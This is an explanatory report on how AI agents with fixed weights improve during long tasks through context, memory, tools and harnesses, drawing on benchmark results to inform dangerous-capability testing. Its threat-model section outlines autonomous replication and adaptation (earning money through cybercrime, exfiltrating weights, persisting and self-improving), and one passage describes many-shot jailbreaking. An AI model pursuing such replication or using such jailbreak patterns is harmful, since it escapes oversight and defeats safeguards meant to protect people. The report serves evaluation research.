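# How AI agents gain capability during a long task through tools, memory and in-context learning

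## What can change in an AI agent while its weights stay fixed?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a computer command. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as input for its next proposal. Agents write software, analyse data and operate other programs, sometimes for hours on one task. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents run on a frozen model, meaning one whose weights don't change during use, because continual retraining is costly and complicated.

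An agent can get better at its work while its model's weights stay fixed. It collects results from earlier steps, keeps notes, writes small programs, and in some set-ups edits the program that runs it. This is convenient for users but makes it harder to test for dangerous capabilities, because what an agent can do after a week of work may differ from what it could do at the start of the test.

### One question about a database

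Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a task that shows how the parts of an agent work. The agent answers forty questions about a database of Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. It isn't told how the ten tables are organised. The researchers also disguised the column names (the price column is "prc") and stored electronics prices in whole cents and the others in dollars. The agent may run up to fifteen exploratory queries before answering each question. Question eight asks how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data.

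Suppose an agent gets this question with no prior information about the database. In the first turn, a program called the harness (some papers say scaffold) puts together a text containing the instructions, the question and a description of the one available tool, which runs a database query. The model reads this text and writes a query that lists the tables. The harness runs the query and appends the ten table names to the text. In the second turn, the model reads the whole text again, now including the first query and its result, and requests a few rows of a table named g2_reviews, where a column named "vrf" holds ones and zeros. In the third turn, it counts the rows where vrf equals 1, and then it answers. The exact turns are invented, but Asawa and colleagues report that an agent needs two or three exploratory queries when it starts without this information, and one when it already has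 the names of the table and the column.

Nothing inside the model changed during those turns. *Phronix* (2026) describes a model as stateless, meaning that it samples a new answer on every call and keeps only what the caller puts back into the prompt. The model could write the right query in the third turn because its prompt by then contained the names g2_reviews and vrf. Researchers call this in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the context rather than the weights.

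The text can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the limit on how much the model can read at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long run processes far more text than the window holds, and the total it is allowed is its token budget. When the history outgrows the window, the harness has to drop some of it or replace the earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

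A harness manages the context window, among other jobs. *SkVM* (2026) also lists connecting to the model, registering tools and dispatching tool calls, and names Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw as widely used harnesses. Some harnesses can run sub-agents in parallel, while others run one step after another with little more than file and shell commands, so the same model can make a stronger agent in one harness than in another. The terminology is not settled. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "agent" and "harness" for the same program, but the wider sense of "agent", meaning the model and the harness together, is more useful for questions about capability.

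### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, puts every form of learning by an agent into one rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for everything the agent retains outside them. The experience e consists of the agent's actions and their results, with any feedback on them. U is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones. The index n counts learning updates, not actions, since an agent may take twenty actions and then write a single note about them. Ordinary training changes θ. For a frozen model the rule becomes

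Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and the weights come out exactly as they went in.

Behaviour still changes, because the probability that the agent takes a given action depends on both θ and s. With an empty s, the probability that the model opens with the correct count on g2_reviews is close to zero, since nobody would guess that name. Once the name is in the context, the probability may be close to one. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes methods that fine-tune a model, or apply reinforcement learning to it, in the middle of a task. The rule excludes these methods from the frozen case because they change θ, however briefly they train.

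The first component of s is the context, which is all the model reads. A note in a file cannot affect the model's next action until the harness loads it into the context. *Phronix* concludes that an agent must reconstruct from scratch whatever the harness fails to load.

Persistent memory consists of records kept outside the context that the agent can read later in the same run or in a later one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, borrows psychologists' distinction between episodic memory, which holds particular events, and semantic memory, which holds general facts. For example, "The query on question three failed because there is no column named price" is an episode, while "Electronics prices are in cents" is a fact, which is more useful at question thirty. Rewriting episodes as general lessons is called consolidation, and in most current systems it happens only when a developer's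 rule or a prompt triggers it. Du also points to a weakness in any such store. The agent's decisions determine what goes into memory, and the memory then shapes its decisions, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

Tools and skills store ways of doing things. A tool is a piece of code that the agent can call, such as a function that converts any price in the database to dollars. A skill is a stored procedure, which *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that selects the actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent or another program can call it. For example, a skill for answering counting questions might apply whenever a question asks for a number within one product group. It would find the group's table, check the column on a sample, run the count, and stop when two ways of counting agree.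 The paper distinguishes a skill from a plan, which an agent normally makes once and then discards. A skill can be written as a page of English instructions or as a Python script.

Harness code is the least obvious part of s, and *Continual Learning Exam* treats it inconsistently. In the benchmark's own runs, harness code has a separate symbol and stays fixed along with the weights, but the paper's comparison of learning methods counts changes to prompts, tools, memory rules and control code as changes to s. The broader definition suits the question of capability better, because an agent with write access to its own program can change that program just as it can change its notes. The code that decides what to write down and what to load is part of U, so if that code also belongs to s, a new state can include a new update rule, and the agent may improve its own ability to learn. *Recursive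 Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a limited version of this that keeps the weights fixed and updates the mechanisms controlling what the model receives from memory.

### Agent state and world state

All of this is agent state, which is what the agent has accumulated outside its weights. The agent's steps also change its surroundings, and those changes (files, accounts, access, money) are world state. *Continual Learning Exam* gives the example of a record in an office application, which belongs to the environment, while a summary of it in the model's context belongs to the agent. The benchmark resets its simulated applications to a prescribed starting point at each new task but lets the agent keep its memories and skills.

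An agent's surroundings can also change without any action by the agent, and its saved state can then become misleading even though nobody has edited it. Asawa and colleagues migrate the database after question twenty. Among other changes, they add a column "prc_v2" with updated electronics prices and leave the old column in place. An agent whose notes give "prc" as the price column will write a query that runs without error but returns an out-of-date price.

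The two sometimes overlap. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, gives evidence that an environment can serve as external memory. If the database agent had permission to add a table with every price in dollars, that table would be both a change in the world and a memory aid. In the same benchmark's sales-forecasting task, the workspace carries over from one year to the next, so an agent can leave its scripts and fitted models there and reuse them later.

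A workable test for separating agent state from world state is whether something would move with the agent if it were copied to an empty machine, along with its notes, its scripts and anything else its harness can load. A password saved in a note would move, so it is agent state, but the account it opens is world state. Without a test like this, it is hard to tell whether an agent does better at a late step because it has better procedures or because an earlier step changed the environment in a way that helped.

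### Three ways to gain

The most consequential gain is that an agent can do a task it previously could not. In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent reads ninety scans of a band of radio spectrum and reports which channels have a transmitter, including transmitters that are currently silent. However well a model reasons, a single scan gives it no evidence of a transmitter that is not broadcasting. An agent that saw a signal at 395 MHz in two of the six earlier scans can report that transmitter because it has information that a fresh agent lacks.

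State can also make an agent reliable at a task it could previously do only some of the time. An agent seeing electronics prices for the first time may or may not infer that headphones listed at 4999 are priced in cents and divide by a hundred. If its context includes "electronics prices are in cents", it is much less likely to make a mistake.

An agent can also learn to do a task it already does reliably with less work, as when one query replaces three. This matters because agents work under limits. Suppose a question takes eighteen queries for an agent that starts with no knowledge of the database, and nine for one that has a map of the tables. Under a limit of fifteen queries, only the agent with the map can answer it.

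Benchmark scores often mix gains in ability with gains in efficiency. In the database task, a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the fifteen allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that always answers correctly after three queries averages 0.80, and so does an agent that always uses one query and answers six out of seven questions correctly. A higher average therefore does not show whether the agent can do new things or does the old ones with less effort, and this difference matters a lot when assessing dangerous capabilities.

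### Measuring the gain

A score that climbs over the course of a run is weak evidence of learning, since the later questions may simply be easier. Asawa and colleagues deal with this by giving the same agent the same question in two conditions, once with its accumulated state and once from a fresh start, with no accumulated state at all. The gain is the difference:

g = score with state − score from a fresh start

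Whatever makes the question easy or hard for that particular agent enters both scores and cancels. (*Continual Learning Exam* leaves this comparison to separate work.) Tasks have different scales, so the researchers also divide by the room for improvement that the agent had:

normalised gain = g / (maximum score − fresh-start score)

They compute it from average scores over a whole task. They note a precedent in education, Richard Hake's 1998 survey of test results from about six thousand physics students.

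Suppose an agent scores 0.48 with its state and 0.30 from a fresh start, on a task where the maximum is 0.90. The gain is 0.18 and the room for improvement was 0.60, so the normalised gain is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. A second agent on the same task goes from 0.75 to 0.84. Its gain is only 0.09, but its room for improvement was 0.15, so its normalised gain is 60%. Neither figure replaces the score, because an agent can gain a lot and still be poor at the task, or score well without having learned anything. The gain can also be negative. If stale notes lower the first agent's score from 0.30 to 0.24, its normalised gain is −10%.

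The maximum may be unrealistic or inaccurate. In the database task it is 1.0, which requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, and no agent could do that on a database it has never seen. In the benchmark's poker task it is 9.49 big blinds per hand, estimated by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy in advance. An error in such an estimate changes the normalised gain but not g. Neither formula accounts for how much experience the agent needed to improve. For example, an agent that answers question eight with one query has already used queries on the previous seven questions.

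### Self-improvement in threat models

Some threat models treat the AI system itself as the actor, and from early on these have allowed for the agent to change. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described a set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which has since become METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They defined a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without human help: earn an income, by freelancing or cybercrime; turn its money and other assets into more computing power; set up its weights and scaffolding on new machines and "make improvements to itself"; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The system does not have to be able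 to escape from its developer, because the researchers wanted the threshold to apply even if the weights were stolen or leaked. "Improvements to itself" can include changes to the weights, since the researchers also had in mind copies that fine-tune themselves or train successors. But they also list better scaffolding, which an agent can write without changing its weights.

Kinniment and colleagues also asked that assessments consider the most powerful agents anyone might build from a model, allowing for advances in fine-tuning and scaffolding. Their own harnesses left room for such advances. The simplest one dropped the earliest actions from the context whenever the text grew too long, without keeping a summary or notes. Their four agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time, completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and they judged the agents far from capable of ARA. They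 added that this result set no upper bound on the risk from the same models if others built better agents from them. Their request concerns improvements that people make between tests, but an agent that writes its own tools and procedures can make some of these improvements during a run. Later tests have not always covered this part of the definition of ARA. RepliBench, a suite by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four domains, which are obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting there, and does not include self-improvement. The five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded on many of the components.

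## How much does an agent learn from what is in its context?

An agent can improve during a run even without writing notes or tools, because the record of earlier steps in its context lets it repeat what worked and avoid what failed. How much it improves depends on how well the model uses a long text and on what the harness does when the text no longer fits in the context window.

### How a frozen model learns from text

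Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each position in a text can draw information from earlier positions through an operation called attention. The network computes a query vector q for the current position i, and a key vector k and a value vector v for every position j up to that point. It then takes a weighted average of the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

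Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the numbers aᵢⱼ add up to 1. A position whose key closely matches the query contributes heavily to the average. Training fixes the rules for computing queries, keys and values, but the aᵢⱼ depend on the text, so changing the context changes what a frozen model computes.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple attention circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. An agent in the database task that has just written "g2_" can find the earlier "g2_" in its context and continue with "reviews". The researchers found that these circuits form abruptly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text. When they disabled the circuits in small models,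 most of the in-context learning went away. For large models, their evidence was only correlational.

Copying doesn't explain how an agent works out a rule that nobody has written down. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on lists of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen linear functions. Given a few examples of a new function, the network predicted the next output about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method, with no change to its weights. In effect, it fitted a small model to the examples while reading them. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn this way, but not how often commercial models do, because it used small networks trained only for this task.

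Longer context windows later let researchers supply far more examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training text, when given hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a handful. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The more dialogues the prompt held, the more often the model complied with a new request. This change also came entirely from the context, though it was in the model's willingness rather than its ability.

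Researchers prepared the examples in both studies. An agent at work has only its own record, which keeps growing and includes wrong guesses and dead ends.

### What happens when the record gets long

Models use some parts of a long text less well than others. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the document that contained an answer to different places in the prompt, and accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or the end. Newer models handle long texts better, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) still mentions that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance.

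The crudest way to make room in a full context window is to delete the oldest messages, which in the database task would be the ones where the agent worked out the tables. Compaction keeps more, because a summary can preserve "Electronics prices are in cents" in a few words. But the summary's writer, usually the model, has to choose what to keep before seeing the later questions. For example, the database has a decoy column of out-of-date average ratings, which is filled in for only 30% of office products. A summary written after ten questions about prices could easily leave that out. If a later question concerns ratings, the agent will either need extra queries to find the problem again or use the bad column without noticing.

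### Measuring the gain on six tasks

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench, the source of the database task, to measure how much agents learn from their own record. It has 301 problems across six tasks. The problems within a task share a structure that the agent isn't told and could not know from training, but earlier problems give evidence about it. Two or three specialists reviewed each task and judged whether it was realistic and whether experience ought to help.

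The researchers ran nearly every agent five times on each task, shuffling the order of problems within each stage, with fresh-start runs as the control. The simplest agent keeps its entire history in the context and drops nothing until the window is full. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this agent had the highest normalised gain of all, at 25.4% of its room for improvement. That figure is an average over six very different results, which follow from the totals that Asawa and colleagues publish for each task:

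| Task | What the agent has to discover | Problems | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | Growth rates and price effects at three furniture stores | 12 | 71% |
| Database questions | Table names, column names and units | 40 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | Thirteen channels, some of them silent for long periods | 90 | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | Where the code is and how to test it, in two projects | 19 | 23% |
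| Patient survival | Risk factors shared by five biased studies | 20 | 7% |
| Poker | The fixed strategies of three opponents | 120 | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the average, and the mean of the other five tasks is only 16%. In the forecasting task, the agent receives one store's sales for the past year and must forecast demand at all three stores. Older data disappears from the files it is given, so an agent that has kept the older data knows much more. Its average score rises from 0.43 with a fresh start to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

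In the database task, the same agent's score rises from 0.16 to 0.38. Part of this gain comes from efficiency. But Asawa and colleagues also found that the agent often scored zero on a question when it started fresh, because it answered wrongly or ran out of queries, and that this happened less often when it had its history. So some of the gain comes from questions that the agent could not otherwise answer within the query limit.

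Agents showed almost no learning on the survival task, although the specialists judged it learnable. The agent has to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using studies that name their variables differently and enrol unrepresentative patients. It gets no score between studies, so it can check its conclusions only against each other, and every agent that Asawa and colleagues tested seemed to be misled by spurious correlations. The agent with the largest gain did better than it had from a fresh start, but its estimates were still worse, on average, than assigning each study's overall survival rate to every group.

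In poker, Sonnet wins 2.64 big blinds per hand when it starts fresh and 2.83 with its history. The standard error is about 0.16, so the difference could be luck. Both are far below the simulated expert's 9.49, so Sonnet still has plenty to learn. Asawa and colleagues also describe the gain in bug fixing as minimal, but by their own totals it is 23%, about the same as in radio monitoring.

### Does managing the context help?

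Among the other agents, Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, compact their history automatically. The notepad agent rewrites a page of notes at each turn. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems that extract lessons from experience and supply them later. The costs are for one pass through all six tasks.

| Agent | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
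| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex (one run) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
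| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their comparison with ACE supports this, since ACE has less than half the gain of full context with the same model and costs over three times as much. Mem0's gain is practically equal to that of full context, so that comparison doesn't support the conclusion. The margins of error for Sonnet with full context and Claude Code overlap, so neither is clearly better, though Claude Code did better on the database, with a normalised gain of 43.6%.

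The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The researchers ran the fresh-start control only once for each agent and task, and the margins reflect only variation among the runs with state. An unusually good or bad control run would therefore shift a gain without widening its margin.

History can also make an agent perform worse. Sonnet with a notepad won 2.64 big blinds per hand when it started with no experience of its opponents, but only 0.96 with its notes. Poker results are noisy, but this drop is about seven times the standard error, so the notes apparently made it play worse.

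### When what the agent learned stops being true

The database migration after question twenty tests whether an agent can give up a belief. Besides adding the new price column, Asawa and colleagues add "_legacy" to the name of the table of musical instrument attributes, delete some of its rows, and create a table to replace it. They split the review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and blank out 30% of the original values. They also add a column for verified purchases of office products but fill only 70% of its rows.

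If a table has been renamed, a query to the old name fails and the agent knows to look again. A query that uses the old dates, however, runs without an error and leaves out almost a third of the reviews. Distrusting everything old also causes mistakes, because an agent that switches to the new column for verified purchases will miss 30% of the rows. The agent therefore has to check each remembered fact against the data, which takes queries that its memory was supposed to save. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often hold on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers are wrong.

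To see where agents lose ground, they divide the normalised gain into two parts. Stability is the part earned on the first problem after each change of conditions, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the part earned on all the other problems, after some feedback under the current conditions:

stability = (share of problems that come first after a change) × (average gain on them) / (room for improvement)

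plasticity = (share of all other problems) × (average gain on them) / (room for improvement)

The opening problem of the task counts as a first problem too. The two parts add up to the normalised gain, but they can have very different sizes. If the database before and after the migration counts as two sets of conditions, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability. The gain on question 1 is zero because the agent has no experience to use. Suppose stale beliefs lower its score by 0.2 on question 21, while it gains 0.3 on average on the thirty-eight questions that count towards plasticity, with a room for improvement of 0.8. Stability is 0.05 × (−0.1)/0.8, or −0.6%, and plasticity is 0.95 × 0.3/0.8, or 35.6%. The total of 35.0% looks good even though the agent did worse on question 21, the only question where its knowledge had just become outdated.

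By this measure, Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable agent but adapted less well to new information. Full-context agents and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so they improved mainly through repeated exposure to the same conditions and kept little of that improvement when conditions changed.

In one run of the sales task, an agent gave too much weight to its latest result. After a score of 0.945, it decided it had overestimated demand for a king bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same product and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The two scores hardly differ, and the agent had years of sales data that should have kept its forecast steady.

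In the survival task, an agent made the opposite mistake: it failed to use relevant evidence from its earlier record. By the fifteenth dataset, it had seen studies that recorded family history, a protein level and education. The new dataset lacked these variables, so the agent decided that the 28 groups defined by them did not apply and submitted the same three survival figures for every group.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

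*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so an agent that learns nothing on level 1 will probably get stuck by level 3. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

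The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a typical successful human. If the human took h actions on a level and the agent took a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, with at most a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the foundation stops agents at five times the human count to save money. Later levels carry more weight.

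The score combines success and efficiency, as in the database task. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%, but an agent might also get that score by matching the human on most levels and never finishing the rest. There is also no control in which the agent plays a late level without remembering the early ones, so the score doesn't isolate what the agent learned. But an agent can hardly do well without learning, since it starts with no information about the game.

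When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

### The argument over the harness

ARC Prize wanted to test models rather than the skill of the people who build harnesses for them, so it gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and told it that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". An earlier test supported this approach. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

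ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the reasoning of two earlier models with a written solution for each public game to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI later did a similar analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to the harness. The model wrote private reasoning before each action, and the harness discarded it afterward. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

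OpenAI changed two general settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it compacted the context instead of deleting parts of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, and the comparison with Opus 5 is shaky because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from a private set. The two sets differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which is harder. The comparison between 13.3% and 38.3% is sounder because the model and games are the same. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly.

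### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves private reasoning between turns and compacts long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second. Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results, all on the private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores, allow a closer comparison:

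| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The adapter run scored higher and cost less at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences among the adapter scores mean little, but the adapter's lead of 36 to 80 points at every setting is much too consistent to be chance.

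The row for no reasoning complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning turned off, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the two interfaces, probably accounts for most of the gap at that setting. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A test that switched on one feature at a time would settle both points.

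On the Standard harness, Astra tried to make the most of what it could carry forward by writing notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and dense than those of other models. Even so, they evidently left out things that Astra needed later, or Astra had to spend effort reconstructing them. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

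The gap shows that an agent can look weaker or stronger than a person depending on how its harness preserves its history. The adapter has no special knowledge of the games, so Astra's understanding of them must come from its weights and its experience in each game. On this harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A tester with only the Standard score would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do in a setting that OpenAI's customers already have.

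The 37-point gap is between two ways of retaining experience, because Astra also keeps notes on the Standard harness. Measuring how much Astra learned from its context would require a control with no memory of earlier levels, which would presumably score lower than Astra did on either harness. The gap also doesn't measure progress between models. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, as TNW acknowledged after publishing it too. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

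Near-perfect scores on these games also don't mean that agents now learn reliably from experience in general. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a rule the agent discovers on level 1 is still true on level 5. The database in Continual Learning Bench changes halfway through, and a system that an agent tried to break into could also change if its owner replaced a password or closed an account. An agent with a perfect record of its history would then have outdated information in that record.

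## Does a persistent memory keep making an agent better?

An agent whose history no longer fits in its context window has to store what it has learned somewhere else. In many designs, a model turns each finished task into a short lesson and revises the stored lessons as new tasks come in. This often helps at first, but there is much less evidence that it keeps helping as experience accumulates. In several tests from 2026, agents ended up no better than they had been without memory.

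### The write, manage and read loop

Du describes an agent with memory in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, such as a request or the result of a tool call. R retrieves the parts of the memory M that seem relevant. The model π then chooses an action a based on the input, those memories and the agent's current goals g. The second equation is the earlier update rule applied to memory alone, where o is the action's outcome and r is any score. U both writes and manages memory, so it can add an entry, merge overlapping entries, resolve a contradiction or delete something.

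Each part can fail separately. In the database task, the agent might never write down that electronics prices are in cents. It might record this but later shorten the note to "prices are in cents", which is wrong for office products. Or it might keep a correct note but fail to load it when a question about electronics comes up.

### From raw records to playbooks

The simplest memory keeps a record of each attempt, including its actions, their results and the final outcome, and loads some or all of these records as examples for the next task. The records preserve every detail, but they take up a lot of space in the context window.

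*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short criticism of its own failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. *Agent Workflow Memory*, or AWM (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), works across tasks. A model looks for recurring routines in past attempts, replaces specific details with blanks ("search for [product]") and adds the resulting workflows to the prompt for later tasks.

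Later systems maintain a document that grows with experience. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the model revises a page of strategies and code after each problem, without being told the right answers. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a reflector role proposes lessons from each attempt, and a curator role decides which to add to a list or use to change existing entries. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extracts strategies from failures as well as successes and retrieves those that came from similar tasks.

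The papers that introduced these systems report large gains over the same model without memory:

| System | Model | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | GPT-4 | Short programming problems | 80% | 91% |
| AWM | GPT-4 | WebArena (tasks on websites) | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | GPT-4o | Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzles) | about 10% | 99% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 42.4% | 59.4% |
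| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |

Some of these tests suit memory unusually well. In the Game of 24, players make 24 out of four numbers. GPT-4o found a Python program that solves such puzzles, saved it and reused it to solve nearly all of the test's puzzles. Reflexion's gain comes from retrying the same problem, so it doesn't show that a lesson from one problem helps with a different one.

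### Reruns by other researchers

The gains shrink when other teams run these systems on newer models. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them using DeepSeek V4 Flash on household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and AppWorld. The agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 81.6% with AWM, 81.7% with ReasoningBank and 80.3% with ExpeL, an older system that keeps editing one list of rules.

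An average can hide two opposite effects, because a memory may rescue tasks the agent used to fail and also spoil tasks it used to solve. Suppose an agent solves a share p of tasks without memory. If memory fixes a share f of its failures and breaks a share b of its successes, the gain is

g = (1 − p)f − pb

If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks without memory (p = 0.8), and the memory fixes 30% of its failures (f = 0.3) but breaks 10% of its successes (b = 0.1), its success rate falls by 2 percentage points (0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02). This happens because the agent has four times as many successes to break as failures to fix. A strong agent therefore needs a more accurate memory than a weak one to break even.

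Some of this breakage is due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier runs. The older memory systems broke about as many tasks, or more. The researchers also had a language model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory. It traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one household task, the agent followed a stored rule that the job was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the attempt that had produced the rule contradicted it.

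AWM did worse in *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). With Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent without memory solved 388 of 707 tasks across eight domains, while one with AWM solved 312 and did worse in seven of the domains. Both teams were presenting rival designs and had to adapt the older ones to their own set-ups, so the older designs may not have performed at their best. But ACE's gain was also small in Continual Learning Bench, which was not presenting a rival memory system.

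### Memories that help and then stop helping

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied what happens when a model keeps revising its lessons. Their most controlled test uses coloured-grid puzzles. The model sees several pairs of input and output grids and writes a program that turns each input into its output. Every puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring.

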